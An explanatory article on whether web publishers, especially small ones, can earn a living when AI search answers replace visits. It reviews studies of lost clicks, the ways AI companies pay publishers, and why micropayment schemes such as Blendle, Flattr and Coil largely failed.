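# Can web publishers earn a living when AI answers replace visits? Micropayments, payment per citation and the position of small creators

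## How did free websites earn money before AI answers?

Most of the web is free to read. Newspapers, hobbyists and one-person cooking blogs earn money from advertisers, shops that pay a commission and the few readers who subscribe. All of that income depends on people opening the page.

For many questions nobody has to any more. An AI answer is text that a search engine or chatbot writes in reply to a question, often from web pages, in place of a list of links. A reader who finds what she wants in the answer has no reason to open the pages it came from, and their publishers earn nothing from her. (A publisher, in this sense, is anyone who puts original work on the web for an audience, from a newspaper group to one person with a blog. A small publisher is a site that one person or a few people run, with no staff to negotiate licences.)

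AI companies, network operators and trade bodies have proposed several schemes for paying publishers when machines read their pages, to make up for lost human visits. Whether any of these schemes could support a small publisher depends partly on how much those visits earned.

### Pages in exchange for visitors

A search engine starts with a crawler, a program that automatically requests web pages. Each request for one page is called a fetch. Google's search has three stages. Its crawler, Googlebot, discovers pages and downloads their text, images and video. Google then works out what each page is about and stores the result in its index, a very large database. When someone types a query, Google matches it against the index and shows the most relevant pages. Google sells only advertisements in search and accepts no payment for crawling, indexing or ranking pages.

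The publisher lets the search engine copy its pages for free and gets referrals in return, which are visits that reach a site through a link on another service. *Making AI search smarter*, a post by Conroy on Cloudflare's blog, describes this as a simple bargain that held for nearly 30 years: "Being discoverable and getting paid were the same thing." Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of more than a fifth of the web, now sells publishers the means to charge AI companies, so it has a commercial reason to call the old bargain broken. *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, gives much the same history. When Google began indexing news sites around the turn of the century, publishers gave it their content to list in exchange for referrals, and within a decade those referrals were the main driver of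 publishers' revenue.

No contract set the terms between search engines and publishers. A publisher who disliked the terms could opt out of crawling, but would then largely disappear from the search results.

Publishers had to make money from their visitors themselves, and small sites mostly do so through advertising. An ad-management company such as Mediavine or Raptive puts advertising slots on the pages, sells each slot by automatic auction while the page loads, and pays the publisher a share, so the site's owner never has to speak to an advertiser. Google's *Spaceships & Laser Beams*, a promotional profile of a recipe site with that name, describes one success, in which advertising let the owner keep every recipe free and the income grew until her husband could leave his job.

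Affiliate links are a second source of income. The publisher links to a product in a shop, and the shop pays a commission if the reader buys it. Bauman (2026), in *How Carrie Forrest Is Rebuilding After Losing 80% of Her Traffic*, interviewed a food blogger who earned money from both advertising and affiliate links. Around 2022, her site, Clean Eating Kitchen, had nearly a million page views a month. Advertising brought in $20,000 to $30,000 a month, and Amazon paid her about $35,000 in affiliate commission over the year. Roughly 90% of her revenue depended on page views.

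Subscriptions depend on visits less directly. A subscriber pays by the month or year however often she reads, but she usually first found the site through a search or a shared link. When visits fall, the site has fewer people to turn into subscribers the next year. Publishers who sell their own courses or cookbooks lose potential buyers in the same way.

### What one visit brings in

Publishers count this income by the thousand. The trade's abbreviation is RPM, for "revenue per mille", and it causes some confusion, because companies divide the same earnings by different things. Raptive's *What's the difference between RPM and Page RPM?* sets out the two usual versions. Revenue per thousand visits is

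(advertising earnings in a period ÷ visits in the same period) × 1,000.

The other version divides by page views. One visit (a "session" in the trade) can include several page views, as when a reader opens a soup recipe and then one for bread, so earnings per thousand visits are higher than earnings per thousand page views. Mediavine's *What Is RPM?* gives the example of a site that earns $10 from 1,000 page views spread over 800 visits, which is $10 per thousand page views and $12.50 per thousand visits. *It's time for new RPM terminology*, which Raptive published under its earlier name, CafeMedia, puts the usual gap at 20 to 25%.

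An invented site will help in comparing the payment schemes with the old income. Suppose one person runs a recipe site with 100,000 visits a month, all of its income comes from advertising, and it earns $20 per thousand visits. That makes $2,000 a month, or 2 cents a visit, before hosting, ingredients and tax. The site is an illustration and its figures are round on purpose. It is also small by the industry's measure. It would have about 4,000 page views a day, and the analytics firm Chartbeat counts an outlet as medium-sized only from 10,000. (Outlets in Chartbeat's small class lost 60% of their referrals from traditional search in two years, according to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026).)

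Forrest's site is a good check on the $20 figure because it is also a recipe site and one person now writes it. By May 2026 it was down to about 200,000 page views a month and earned $4,000 to $5,000 from advertising, or $20 to $25 per thousand page views. Adding CafeMedia's gap brings that to roughly $24 to $31 per thousand visits. Productive Blogging's *How much do bloggers REALLY earn in 2026?* gives a broader figure from a survey of 129 bloggers. Those who lived mainly on advertising earned an average of $33.16 per thousand page views. The respondents came from the mailing list, courses and online groups of a site that teaches people to earn money by blogging, so they probably do better than most, and the figure seems to include their income from other sources.

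So $20 per thousand visits is a cautious rate for an established food blog, and an ordinary site could well earn less. In the same survey, bloggers with American readers earned higher rates than those with readers elsewhere, and blogs that used Google's self-service advertising programme earned much lower rates than those that used Raptive or Mediavine. Those two companies accept only sites above a certain size. Raptive's minimum is 25,000 page views a month, which the example site easily exceeds.

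### How an AI answer uses the page

Suppose the example site had a page on lentil soup that gave the quantities and cooking time and said which lentils fall apart. Before AI answers, someone who searched for "lentil soup" saw the page's title and a line or two of text, and had to click to get the quantities. The advertisements loaded with the recipe, and the site earned 2 cents.

An AI answer also begins with crawling. A crawler from a search engine or an AI company downloads the soup page, much as Googlebot always has. No advertiser pays for that fetch, since no person sees the page. Katsur, of the advertising standards body IAB Tech Lab, told the trade publication AdExchanger (*Behind the IAB Tech Lab's new initiative to deal with AI scraping*) that the organisation's research found crawlers returning to pages they had already fetched. He calls it a common misconception that an AI company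 crawls a page only once and stores it. By Conroy's figures, more than half of the crawl traffic from well-behaved bots goes to pages that have not changed.

One use for the copy is training, in which the company builds a model from enormous amounts of text before anyone asks the model a question. The soup page is one document among billions. Training on it slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers instead of storing the recipe for later reference, and the model ends up able to write fluent English about soup, among other things. A chatbot that answers from training alone can produce a decent lentil soup recipe without looking anything up, but it usually has no particular page to link to. The soup page may have helped, but it is hard to tell how much.

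The other use is retrieval, which happens after the user asks a question. The system looks up relevant pages and writes its answer from them. Engineers also call this grounding, because the answer is based on those pages and not only on the model's memory. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of many of its results pages, work this way. According to PPC Land's *Explaining AI Overviews*, the system searches for the user's words and also runs several related searches on parts of the question, a technique Google calls query fan-out. A question about freezing lentil soup might trigger searches on freezing soups, cooked lentils and thawing, and the example site's page could appear in any of them. Google has begun testing a setting, announced in its *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, that lets site owners keep their pages out of this process, but sites that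 opt out get no visits from the AI features.

The model then combines the quantities from one page with the freezing advice from another in new sentences. The old arrangement had no such step. Woahn, who co-founded a company that helps publishers license their work to AI services, contrasts it with earlier upheavals in music and film. Listeners still heard the recording when songs moved from vinyl to CD to streaming, but with AI, a publisher's work can be useful to people who never see it in its original form.

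Training and retrieval are easy to price separately. Woahn expects little lasting income from training and thinks publishers should charge when an AI answer uses their pages. The Brookings commentary objects to treating the two as separate markets, because a retrieval system is useless without a model that can already read and write, and that model learned to do so partly from publishers' pages. On this view, publishers who charge only for retrieval provide the training material for free. Both positions apply to small publishers, since a model may have trained on their pages years ago and an AI answer may also draw on those pages today.

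The citation comes last. It is a link or named credit to a source that appears with the answer, and it is the only point at which the reader might still reach the site. Google's *AI features and your website* describes the links in AI Overviews as a starting point for people who want to learn more, and Google also tells site owners that its AI features may bring them visitors who are more inclined to stay, subscribe or buy. A citation becomes a referral only if the reader clicks it. In a 2025 Pew Research Center study, which Conroy cites, users clicked a link inside Google's AI summary 1% of the time. They clicked an ordinary search result 8% of the time when a summary was present, about half as often as when there was none.

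So a page can supply the information a cook needs without getting a visit. She has her quantities and cooking time, but no advertisement has loaded. If a thousand cooks do the same, the example site earns $20 less.

### Four ways for AI companies to pay

In autumn 2026 a group at Prebid, the organisation behind widely used open-source software for advertising auctions, published a guide to how AI companies pay publishers. *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the guide sorts these arrangements by who pays and what triggers the payment.

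| Way of paying | Who pays | What triggers the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Payment per fetch (Prebid's "pay per access") | The AI company | Its crawler fetches a page |
| Payment per use | Whoever buys the use, such as an AI company | A permitted use of the content, such as summarising or displaying a page |
| Revenue share | The company behind an AI product | The product earns revenue, which the company divides by its own measure of each publisher's contribution |
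| Direct deal | The AI company, with no intermediary | Whatever the contract between the two lays down |

Payment per citation, where the publisher earns something each time its page appears as a source, is one form of payment per use.

Suppose a crawler fetches the soup page once in March, and the AI company's answers draw on that copy 500 times over the following month. The site receives one payment if it is paid per fetch, or 500 if it is paid per use and each appearance in an answer counts as a use. Under a revenue share, the amount depends on how much the product earned that month and on how far, if at all, the company's formula counts the number of answers. Under a direct deal, the publisher might get a fixed annual fee regardless of how often the answers drew on the page.

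Two other proposals are not among Prebid's four. In one, readers pay a few cents for a page, with no AI company involved. In the other, a single collective licence covers many publishers' work, and an organisation collects the fees and shares them out.

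## How many visits do AI answers cost publishers?

The click rates that Conroy quotes come from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). Pew took the March 2025 records of 900 people from a panel of American adults who let an app record the web addresses they visit. These contained 68,879 different Google searches. The records showed what people typed and which page they opened next, but not what Google displayed, so in April the researchers reran every search and noted whether an AI summary appeared. One appeared for 18% of the searches.

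The click rate for ordinary results was 8% on pages with a summary and 15% on pages without one. People also stopped browsing more often when there was a summary (26% against 16%). Some searches were probably put in the wrong group, since Google may show a summary one week and drop it the next. Such errors would normally shrink the gap, so they are unlikely to explain it.

Searches that produce a summary differ from those that don't. Google produced a summary for 60% of queries that began with a word such as "who" or "why", but for only 8% of queries of one or two words. Someone who types the name of a food blog wants to go there and will click the link even if a summary appears. Someone who asks how many grams of lentils are in a cup might have read the number in the preview text and left, even before Google had summaries. Part of the gap in clicks could therefore come from differences in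 what people searched for.

Pew's researchers later reanalysed the same records in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), adjusting for the length and form of each query and for the fact that some people click more than others. The gap remained. For a short query that was not a question, the odds of a click were about half as high when a summary appeared. But people who type similar queries may want different things, and Chapekis and colleagues state that they cannot show that the summaries caused the difference.

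### An experiment with the summaries removed

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) randomly assigned who saw Google's AI summaries, so they could show cause. Their Chrome extension deleted the AI Overview from the results page and moved the other results up to fill the space. Of the 1,065 American participants in early 2026, 396 kept Google as it was, 374 had their Overviews deleted, and the rest were sent to AI Mode, Google's conversational version of search. The extension followed each person for up to two weeks, and hardly anyone whose Overviews were deleted noticed.

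It also recorded whether Google had meant to show an Overview, which was the case for about 42% of searches. Agarwal and Sen could then compare like with like:

| Clicks to other websites per search, without advertisements | Overviews shown | Overviews deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for which Google produced an Overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches for which it did not | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| All searches | 0.52 | 0.64 |

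Overviews reduced clicks by about 38% on the searches where they appeared. On searches without one, the extension had nothing to remove, and the small difference in that row could be due to chance. Across all searches, the loss was about 19%. According to PPC Land, a June 2026 revision of the paper changes the 38% estimate to 39.8%.

Nearly all of the loss came from Overviews at the top of the page, where Google puts more than 80% of them. With an Overview there, the first ordinary result got 0.12 clicks per search instead of 0.23, so the sites ranked first lost the most. Overviews further down made no measurable difference, though Google may place them lower for different kinds of questions.

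People in the AI Mode group clicked through to other sites even less, 0.36 times per search. That figure is less reliable because many of them dropped out or installed another extension to get ordinary search back, and those who stayed may have been people who click less anyway.

The experiment lasted only two weeks and was limited to volunteers from a paid survey platform who used Chrome on a computer. Publishers could lose more visits on phones, because an Overview there may show no sources until the user taps "Show more". The experiment also leaves out people who have stopped searching and ask ChatGPT instead.

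Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, got a smaller figure from a natural experiment. Google turned Overviews on for American users in May 2024 but did not begin to do so in the European Union until early 2025. Using data published by Wikipedia's owner, they compared visits from search engines to the English and German versions of about half a million articles. Each version had at least ten such visits a month before the change. If the English versions lost more search visits than the German ones after May 2024, Overviews are a likely reason. English search visits fell by 5.45% relative to the German versions over the rest of 2024 and by 4.82% relative to the French, a loss of roughly 100 million visits a month.

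Much of the gap between 5% and 19% probably arises because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If American readers account for the whole drop, their search visits fell by around 13%. Overviews may also have been rarer in 2024, and Wikipedia is among the sources they cite most, so an ordinary site could lose more. The Wikipedia estimate is less certain than the experiment's because something else could have made English and German traffic diverge that year. By Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's own test, the result is no longer clear if other causes made the two diverge by more than 40% of their largest divergence before May 2024.

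Some sites may even gain from AI Overviews. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study by Zhang and colleagues in which Reddit communities received more comments after Overviews arrived. Overviews link to Reddit very often.

### Losses by size of site

Neither the experiment nor the Wikipedia study separates small publishers from large ones. Chartbeat does, with traffic data from its own clients. Axios reported the change in referrals from traditional search engines over the two years to early 2026, and PPC Land gives the size of each class:

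| Chartbeat's class | Page views a day | Change in search referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,000 to 10,000 | −60% |
| Medium | 10,000 to 100,000 | −47% |
| Large | More than 100,000 | −22% |

The example recipe site, with 4,000 page views a day, belongs in the top row. Axios attributes the pattern to readers knowing the large publishers by name and going to them directly. A familiar name probably helps within search too, because a visit counts as a search referral when someone types a newspaper's name into Google and clicks the first result, and very short queries seldom bring up an AI Overview.

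A fall of 60% is more than Overviews alone should cause. In the worst case in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, where the Overview appeared at the top of the page, clicks per search were 0.32 with the Overview and 0.60 without it, a loss of 47%. A small site would lose the same share if every search that led to it brought up such an Overview. Small sites may well do worse than the average site in the experiment, but other things happening at the same time could also have reduced their traffic.

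Google changed its ranking system in August 2024, three months after Overviews launched in the United States. A site that drops from second place to twelfth loses most of its search visitors whether or not a summary appears above the results. Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, found that click rates also fell on searches without an Overview, by 41% in the year to September 2025. Publishers also lose visits to AI answers from chatbots, and removing Google's summaries would not bring those visits back. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite Padilla and colleagues (2025), who found that people who start using chatbots search less and visit smaller websites less.

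According to *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025), the visits that news sites lost before May 2024 were mainly direct ones, where the reader goes straight to the site, while search referrals held roughly steady. After May 2024, both fell. Some readers had apparently already lost interest in news sites, but that doesn't explain what happened to recipe blogs. A drop in visits from social media can't explain Chartbeat's table either, because the table counts only search referrals.

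Individual cases are hard to interpret for the same reason. UCLA Anderson Review lists Business Insider among the sites hurt, with a 55% fall in search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025, but Google had no Overviews for the first two of those three years. The Planet D, a travel blog, lost half its traffic in 2024, shortly after Overviews launched. That timing fits better, although the ranking change came in the same year. Carrie Forrest's page views fell from nearly a million a month to 200,000 over about four years, and the total doesn't show how much of the fall Overviews caused.

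The Review also cites an estimate that up to 68% of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to another site. This sounds like a measure of what AI has done, but people often click nothing when there is no summary either. In Pew's records for March 2025, they clicked no result on 85% of the pages without one. (The two figures are not counted in the same way, so the difference between them means little.)

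Click rates may have stopped falling. Seer Interactive's *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026) reports that the decline of 2025 did not continue in January and February 2026, though the agency warns that two months are too few to show a recovery. AdExchanger reported that the share of searches with an AI Overview that ended without a click fell from more than 45% in January 2025 to 38% in October. People could be getting used to the links, or Google could be showing Overviews on more shopping searches, where people would have clicked something anyway. Losing fewer clicks per Overview does not help a publisher much if many more searches show one. At People Inc., a large magazine publisher, the share of its search terms that triggered an Overview rose from 35% to 55% in one quarter of 2025.

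### Visits from AI services

Chatbots send some readers to their sources, but so far very few compared with search. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots, tracks where visitors to its clients' sites come from. Its *State of the Bots* (2025) reports that AI apps supplied 0.102% of all referrals in the second quarter of 2025, and that Google sent 831 visitors for each one from an AI app. By the end of the year, the share was about 0.12% and the ratio 678 to one, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*. Other firms get higher figures with other clients. Digiday also quotes the marketing company Conductor, which puts AI referrals at about 1% of website traffic across ten industries. Search Engine Journal's *Search Referral Traffic Down 60% For Small Publishers, Data Shows* reports that Chartbeat's figure for publishers is below 1%.

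TollBit also publishes a click-through rate, but it measures something different from Pew's 1%, which is the number of clicks on links inside a summary per hundred pages that had a summary. TollBit divides the number of human visitors an AI service sends by the number of pages its bots fetched while answering questions. In the second quarter of 2025, AI services sent an average of one visitor per 135 fetches. If a chatbot starts to fetch ten pages per answer instead of five, the rate halves even though readers click as often as before. Stored copies raise the rate, because one fetch could serve many answers. In TollBit's tests, ChatGPT reused a page for about 30 minutes before fetching it again.

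By this measure, the rate fell from 0.8% in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.27% in the fourth. AI services' share of referrals did not fall over the same months, so some of the drop probably reflects more fetching rather than fewer readers.

Publishers with licensing deals had a far higher rate in the first quarter of 2025, at 8.8%, about what an ordinary Google result on the first page gets. By the fourth quarter it had fallen to 1.33%, still about five times the general rate. Both Brookings and Price (2026), in *Mapping publisher value in the AI marketplace*, describe this fall, using figures from TollBit's *State of the Bots: The Leaky Pipes* (2026), which covers the second half of 2025. When the rate first began to slip, TollBit suggested that OpenAI may have displayed its partners' names and logos prominently beside ChatGPT's answers, and that each partner got less of that space as OpenAI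 signed more of them (almost 40 by mid-2025). Publishers that signed deals in the hope of visitors got very few of them, and small publishers had no deals.

### Google's reply

Google says that clicks from its search engine to websites have been stable since it introduced Overviews. Independent data from the firm Chartbeat supported this in August 2025. Search Engine Roundtable's *Chartbeat* (2025) reported that traffic from Google to 565 American and British news sites had held steady. The data combined search with Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles, so a rise in one could have hidden a fall in the other. A few months later, Chartbeat gave the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism figures for more than 2,500 news sites. Between November 2024 and November 2025, their visits from Google search fell by 33% and those from Discover by 21%, according to the University of Oxford's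 *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*.

Google could still be right about its total. It counts clicks to every website, including shops, Reddit and YouTube, so the total could stay level even if small publishers lost a large share of their visits.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in July 2025 that Overviews were driving over 10% more queries of the types that show them (quoted in *Google’s AI Overviews are hurting clicks*, 2025). More searches mean more chances of a click. Agarwal and Sen found no significant change in how often people searched, but their estimate is too rough to rule out a rise of 10%. If searches did rise by 10% and each yielded 38% fewer clicks, total clicks would be 1.10 × 0.62, or 68% of what they were. Searches would have to rise by about 60% to make up the loss.

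Finally, Google argues that the remaining clicks are of higher quality. In their later results, Agarwal and Sen found no difference between people who saw Overviews and people who did not, either in how long they stayed on the sites they opened or in how often they left at once. This also suggests that the lost visitors were about as valuable as the rest, because the average remaining visit would have been longer if Overviews had turned away only people who would have left quickly.

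The evidence for higher-quality visits is better for chatbots. Digiday reports a Microsoft Clarity analysis of more than 1,200 publisher and news sites, in which 1.34% of visitors from AI chatbots took out a subscription, compared with 0.55% of visitors from search. Chatbot visitors were therefore about two and a half times as likely to subscribe. But Google sends hundreds of visitors for each one from an AI app, so the higher subscription rate doesn't come close to making up for the difference in traffic.

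### Lost visits and lost income

A publisher that loses 60% of its search referrals still has visitors from other sources. Chartbeat's *Pageviews are down, but AI’s impact is complicated* reports that total page views fell only 6% in a year, because readers moved around more within sites and shared more links privately. Large publishers presumably account for most of that total, and a small site that depends on search has fewer other visitors. Suppose 80,000 of the example site's 100,000 monthly visits come from Google. The site would lose about 15,000 visits a month (roughly $300 at 2 cents each) at the experiment's average loss of 19%, and 48,000 (roughly $960) at Chartbeat's 60%.

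Advertising income follows visits closely and may fall a little faster than the referral figures suggest. A reader who arrives for a lentil soup recipe may go on to a bread recipe, so losing her visit can mean losing both page views. At Wikipedia, moves from one article to another make up about 40% of traffic. Subscription income reacts more slowly. Costs can rise as income falls, because the publisher also pays to serve pages to bots.

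A site's risk of losing visits to AI Overviews depends a good deal on the searches that lead people to it. Overviews appear most often on long queries and questions, which people use to look up reference facts and instructions. A recipe site can lose the reader who wants to know how long lentils take to boil, because the summary can answer that in full, but a reader who wants to cook a whole dish has more reason to open the page. Review sites are exposed through shopping searches, which made up 19% of searches with Overviews by October 2025. When a site that relies on affiliate links for income loses a visit, it also loses any commission from that visit.

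TollBit's data show roughly which kinds of sites get the most visitors from chatbots for each page fetched. Sites about consumer technology, special interests and lifestyle got the fewest, probably because the chatbot's answer was enough for most readers. Business and entertainment sites got more. National news sites did comparatively well, receiving 45% of the referrals that AI apps sent to TollBit's clients, compared with 22% of those from Google.

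None of these studies reports local news separately. A local paper has some protection because a summary of last night's council meeting depends on someone having been there, and few other sites will have covered it. But the paper also gets visits from people who want to know when the pool opens or which roads are closed, and a sentence at the top of the results page answers those questions.

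## Could readers pay small sums instead?

Publishers could charge readers a few cents a page without any agreement with AI companies. At 10 cents a page, one paying visitor would bring the example recipe site as much as five visitors who see its advertisements. The site would earn its usual $2,000 a month if one visit in five ended in a payment, and $100 if one in a hundred did.

Micropayments can only raise the income from people who still visit the page, and do not bring back the visits lost to AI answers.

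Engineers have been trying to build micropayment systems since the 1990s. In MilliCent, a project of the computer maker Digital Equipment, users occasionally bought digital tokens from a broker and spent them in tiny amounts on web pages. DSHR's Blog's *MilliCent* (2021) describes the confidence of the time, when the web design expert Jakob Nielsen predicted that most sites without products to sell would move to micropayments in less than two years. *The Nuts and Bolts of Micropayments* (2017), a survey of the technology, reports that two waves of systems, one in the late 1990s and one in the 2000s, largely failed.

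### Taking 10 cents by card

A standard American price for accepting a card online, at processors such as Stripe, is 2.9% of the sale plus a fixed 30 cents. On a 10-cent recipe the fee comes to

(0.029 × 10) + 30 = 30.29 cents,

so the site would lose about 20 cents each time somebody bought one. It would lose money on anything priced below 31 cents, and the fee would take more than a tenth of the price until the price reached about $4.23.

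The usual remedy is to pool the payments. If a reader puts $10 into an account, the card fee is 59 cents. She can then buy a hundred recipes at 10 cents each, so the fee comes to about 0.6 cents per recipe. MilliCent's brokers worked this way. The reader has to open an account with a company that many publishers accept, and the company will want a share. Blendle, a Dutch service that sold single newspaper articles, let publishers keep 70%, according to Fortune (2016). On those terms the recipe site would get 7 cents per recipe, more than three times what it earns from a visit now.

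The card fee explains why a blogger can't just charge 10 cents for a recipe, but it doesn't explain why the pooled systems also failed. In *The case against micropayments*, Odlyzko (2003), a mathematician who had helped invent one of the existing schemes, thought they were already cheap and secure enough. He attributed their failure to economics, sociology and psychology.

### The effort of deciding

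In his 1999 paper *Micropayments and Mental Transaction Costs*, Szabo argues that even if making a payment cost nothing, the effort of deciding whether to buy would still put people off. He calls this effort mental transaction costs.

A cook who finds a lentil soup recipe priced at 10 cents doesn't know how many pages she will want to open this month, so she can't predict her total bill. She also has to pay for the recipe before she can read it and judge whether it is any good. Even if she knew her total bill and the recipe's quality, she would still have to compare the recipe with whatever else the money could buy, including the next recipe on the list.

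Szabo suggests measuring this effort by what the person might have earned in the same time. At $20 an hour, 18 seconds of thought are worth 10 cents. If she takes longer than that to decide, her time is worth more than the price of the recipe. Cutting the price to 1 cent doesn't help much, because a 1-cent recipe is no easier to judge.

Clay Shirky, who writes about the internet, made a similar argument in a 2000 essay, which Technology Liberation Front (2006) quotes at length. Advocates of micropayments wanted a price high enough to matter to the publisher but low enough that readers would pay without thinking. Shirky replied that people think before approving any payment, however small.

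Szabo discusses making the decision easier by having a trusted brand put its logo on the link. The reader then relies on the brand instead of judging each page. But she has to learn and remember which brands are good, and she will only do that for a few. This approach therefore helps a national newspaper more than a recipe site she has never heard of.

Szabo calls his arguments intuitive. An obvious difficulty with them is that people buy plenty of cheap things. The arguments show that the effort exists, but not how many readers it would turn away.

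### Free rivals and flat prices

Suppose five sites publish a decent lentil soup recipe and one of them starts to charge. Most cooks will use one of the other four. If all five charge, whichever site goes back to being free will get most of the visitors, along with the advertising money. In a 2003 essay, Shirky borrowed a term from biology and called free content an "evolutionarily stable strategy" (quoted in Econlib, 2003), meaning that it works whether nobody else is doing it or everybody is.

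Many of those rivals don't need the money. Marginal Revolution's *An argument why micropayments for Internet content will never work* (2003) quotes Shirky's point that many people write to be read and would rather have a large audience that pays nothing than a small one that pays. When newspapers discussed charging together, Shirky argued in *Why Small Payments Won’t Save Publishers* (2009) that free outlets would gain by attacking such a cartel.

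This claim was too pessimistic about newspapers, many of which now have paying subscribers. But in his 2003 essay, Shirky had limited it to work "even moderately close in quality to what is available free", which describes most recipes. An AI answer is one more free substitute, and readers see it before they choose a site.

Odlyzko objects that sellers usually earn more from a bundle. Suppose one reader would pay 40 cents for a soup recipe and 10 cents for a bread recipe, and another would pay 10 cents for the soup and 40 cents for the bread. If the site charges 40 cents a recipe, it sells one to each reader and takes 80 cents. If it charges 10 cents, it sells four and takes 40 cents. If it sells the two recipes together for 50 cents, both readers buy and it takes a dollar. A newspaper would rather sell a subscription than single articles for the same reason. Odlyzko notes that offering both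 the bundle and single articles often earns more than the bundle alone.

Buyers like flat prices too, even when they end up paying more. Odlyzko retells how an AOL customer felt cheated by hourly charges for internet access. The head of AOL checked her account and told her that the flat rate of $19.95 a month would cost her more, but she said she didn't care. Szabo explains buyers' preference for flat fees as a kind of insurance against months when they use more than they expected.

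A flat price also makes people use a service more. Odlyzko's rule of thumb is that usage rises by 50 to 200% when a seller stops charging by the unit. In a trial with libraries, the scientific publisher Elsevier found that readers held back as soon as each article had a price. Serving one more page costs a website almost nothing, so the site has little reason to discourage reading.

According to the post on DSHR's Blog, publishers' preference for advertising is a simpler explanation than those that focus on readers. Readers hated advertisements as well as micropayments, but publishers chose between the two. Advertising paid them whenever someone opened a page, while micropayments required the reader to do something first.

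### Selling articles one at a time

Blendle is the best test of these arguments because it removed several obstacles. It launched in the Netherlands in 2014 with articles from the main Dutch newspapers. Readers had one account for all of them and paid from a balance, so card fees were not a serious problem. They could get a refund for an article they disliked, which dealt with part of Szabo's objection about paying before reading.

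Blendle seemed to work at first. In an essay for Tinius, one of its founders reported that after a year it had more than 250,000 users, many of whom had never paid for journalism before, and had spent nothing on marketing. In 2015 it had 400,000 registered Dutch users, one in five of whom had added money to their account (*Pay-per-article platform Blendle launches in Germany*). Its co-founder Alexander Klöpping said people would pay for the "why" of the news, meaning longer articles that explained events, but not for the "what".

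Two years later, Blendle had more than a million registered users, but only 150,000 of them had ever paid for an article, according to Nieman Lab (2023). The rest had used the free credit that came with a new account. The company that owned the newspaper *NRC Handelsblad* earned about as much from Blendle in a year as it did from 400 of its own subscriptions. *NRC* alone had 241,000 subscribers.

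Blendle stopped selling single articles in the Netherlands in 2019. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch news aggregate website Blendle ditches pay-per-article service* reports that it then had 100,000 users who paid by the article, 60,000 who subscribed to a selection of articles for €10 a month, a staff of 50 and no profit. The subscribers would have brought in up to €600,000 a month. To match that, each pay-per-article user would have had to buy 24 articles a month at 25 cents.

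Publishers disliked having another company between them and their subscribers, and by early 2022 all the major Dutch newspapers had left Blendle's subscription service. Blendle kept selling single articles in Germany and the United States until its new owner ended the sales in September 2023. According to *Blendle shuts down micropayment model due to "very limited user base"*, the owner's chief executive cited a "very limited" number of users there and said that people now expected unlimited access, as they had from Spotify and Netflix.

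The *Winnipeg Free Press* in Canada had a similar result selling articles directly to readers. In 2015 it began charging 27 Canadian cents an article, alongside a monthly subscription at $16.99. Nieman Lab (2016) reported that after about eight months, 4,300 readers had bought at least one article, and those who paid this way spent about $2 a month. Nieman Lab's *In Winnipeg, micropayments aren’t generating big money* (2018) found that the paper still earned less than $100,000 a year from article sales. Its digital advertising revenue fell by $500,000 in 2017.

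By then it had a little over 1,500 paying readers a month, who together bought 600 to 1,000 articles a day, or 12 to 20 each per month. These buyers were regular readers, although micropayments are usually proposed for people who want one article and won't subscribe. The paper used the sales to find likely subscribers, and its publisher estimated that about 15% of buyers later took a full subscription. In May 2018 it had more than 7,000 digital subscribers. At $16.99 each, they would have paid more in one month than article sales brought in over a year.

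### Paying without deciding

Other schemes tried to spare readers from deciding on each payment. Flattr, a Swedish service that opened in 2010, asked users to set a monthly budget and press a button on pages they liked, then divided the budget among those pages. A reader with a €5 budget who pressed the button on 50 pages in a month gave each one 10 cents.

In its first months, Flattr registered 46,056 people and handled €114,057, about €2.50 per registered user, according to company figures cited in Weiß's *Flattr* (2010). By 2017 it had paid 30,000 creators and publishers, according to eyeo, the advertising-software company that bought it that year. But few large publishers had joined and readers often forgot to press the button, so nobody could live on the proceeds, which The Next Web's *Flattr now lets you pay content creators* (2017) called "beer money".

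Flattr's new owner replaced the button with a browser extension that recorded what people read and divided their budget automatically. The owner hoped for 10 million users paying about $5 each. Flattr closed in November 2023.

Coil, an American company founded in 2018, charged members $5 a month and paid a site's owner for every second a member had a page open. Ctrl blog gives the full rate as $0.0001 a second, or 36 cents an hour, so a five-minute visit was worth 3 cents, more than the recipe site gets from its advertisements. But hardly anyone used Coil, whose extension had 4,600 active installations in February 2021. If all of those people had spent five minutes a month on the same site, it would have received $138. Ctrl blog worked out that a creator would need 80,000 such members to earn $2,400 a month, roughly a wage of $15 an hour.

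Small sites that tried it earned much less. The owner of a site with more than 400 mathematics lessons and about 80,000 users a month in term time found that most of her Coil income came from herself and her husband. After she restricted some lessons to members, not one reader joined, as far as she could tell. Another small project received about $5 in its first month, while seven people signed up over the same period to give it $5 a month through an ordinary donation page.

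Setting up the payments also took work. Mozilla's *Innovating on Web Monetization* (2020) warned American creators that they would need to show a driving licence or passport to open a wallet. Mozilla planned to give free Coil memberships to users of one of its browsers, and told creators that the aim was to collect feedback rather than to earn them much. Mozilla Foundation's *An update on our experiment with web monetization* reported that, in a separate trial, nobody maintained the system for several months after a staff member left. The foundation had barely advertised that trial, so the income from it is weak evidence about demand.

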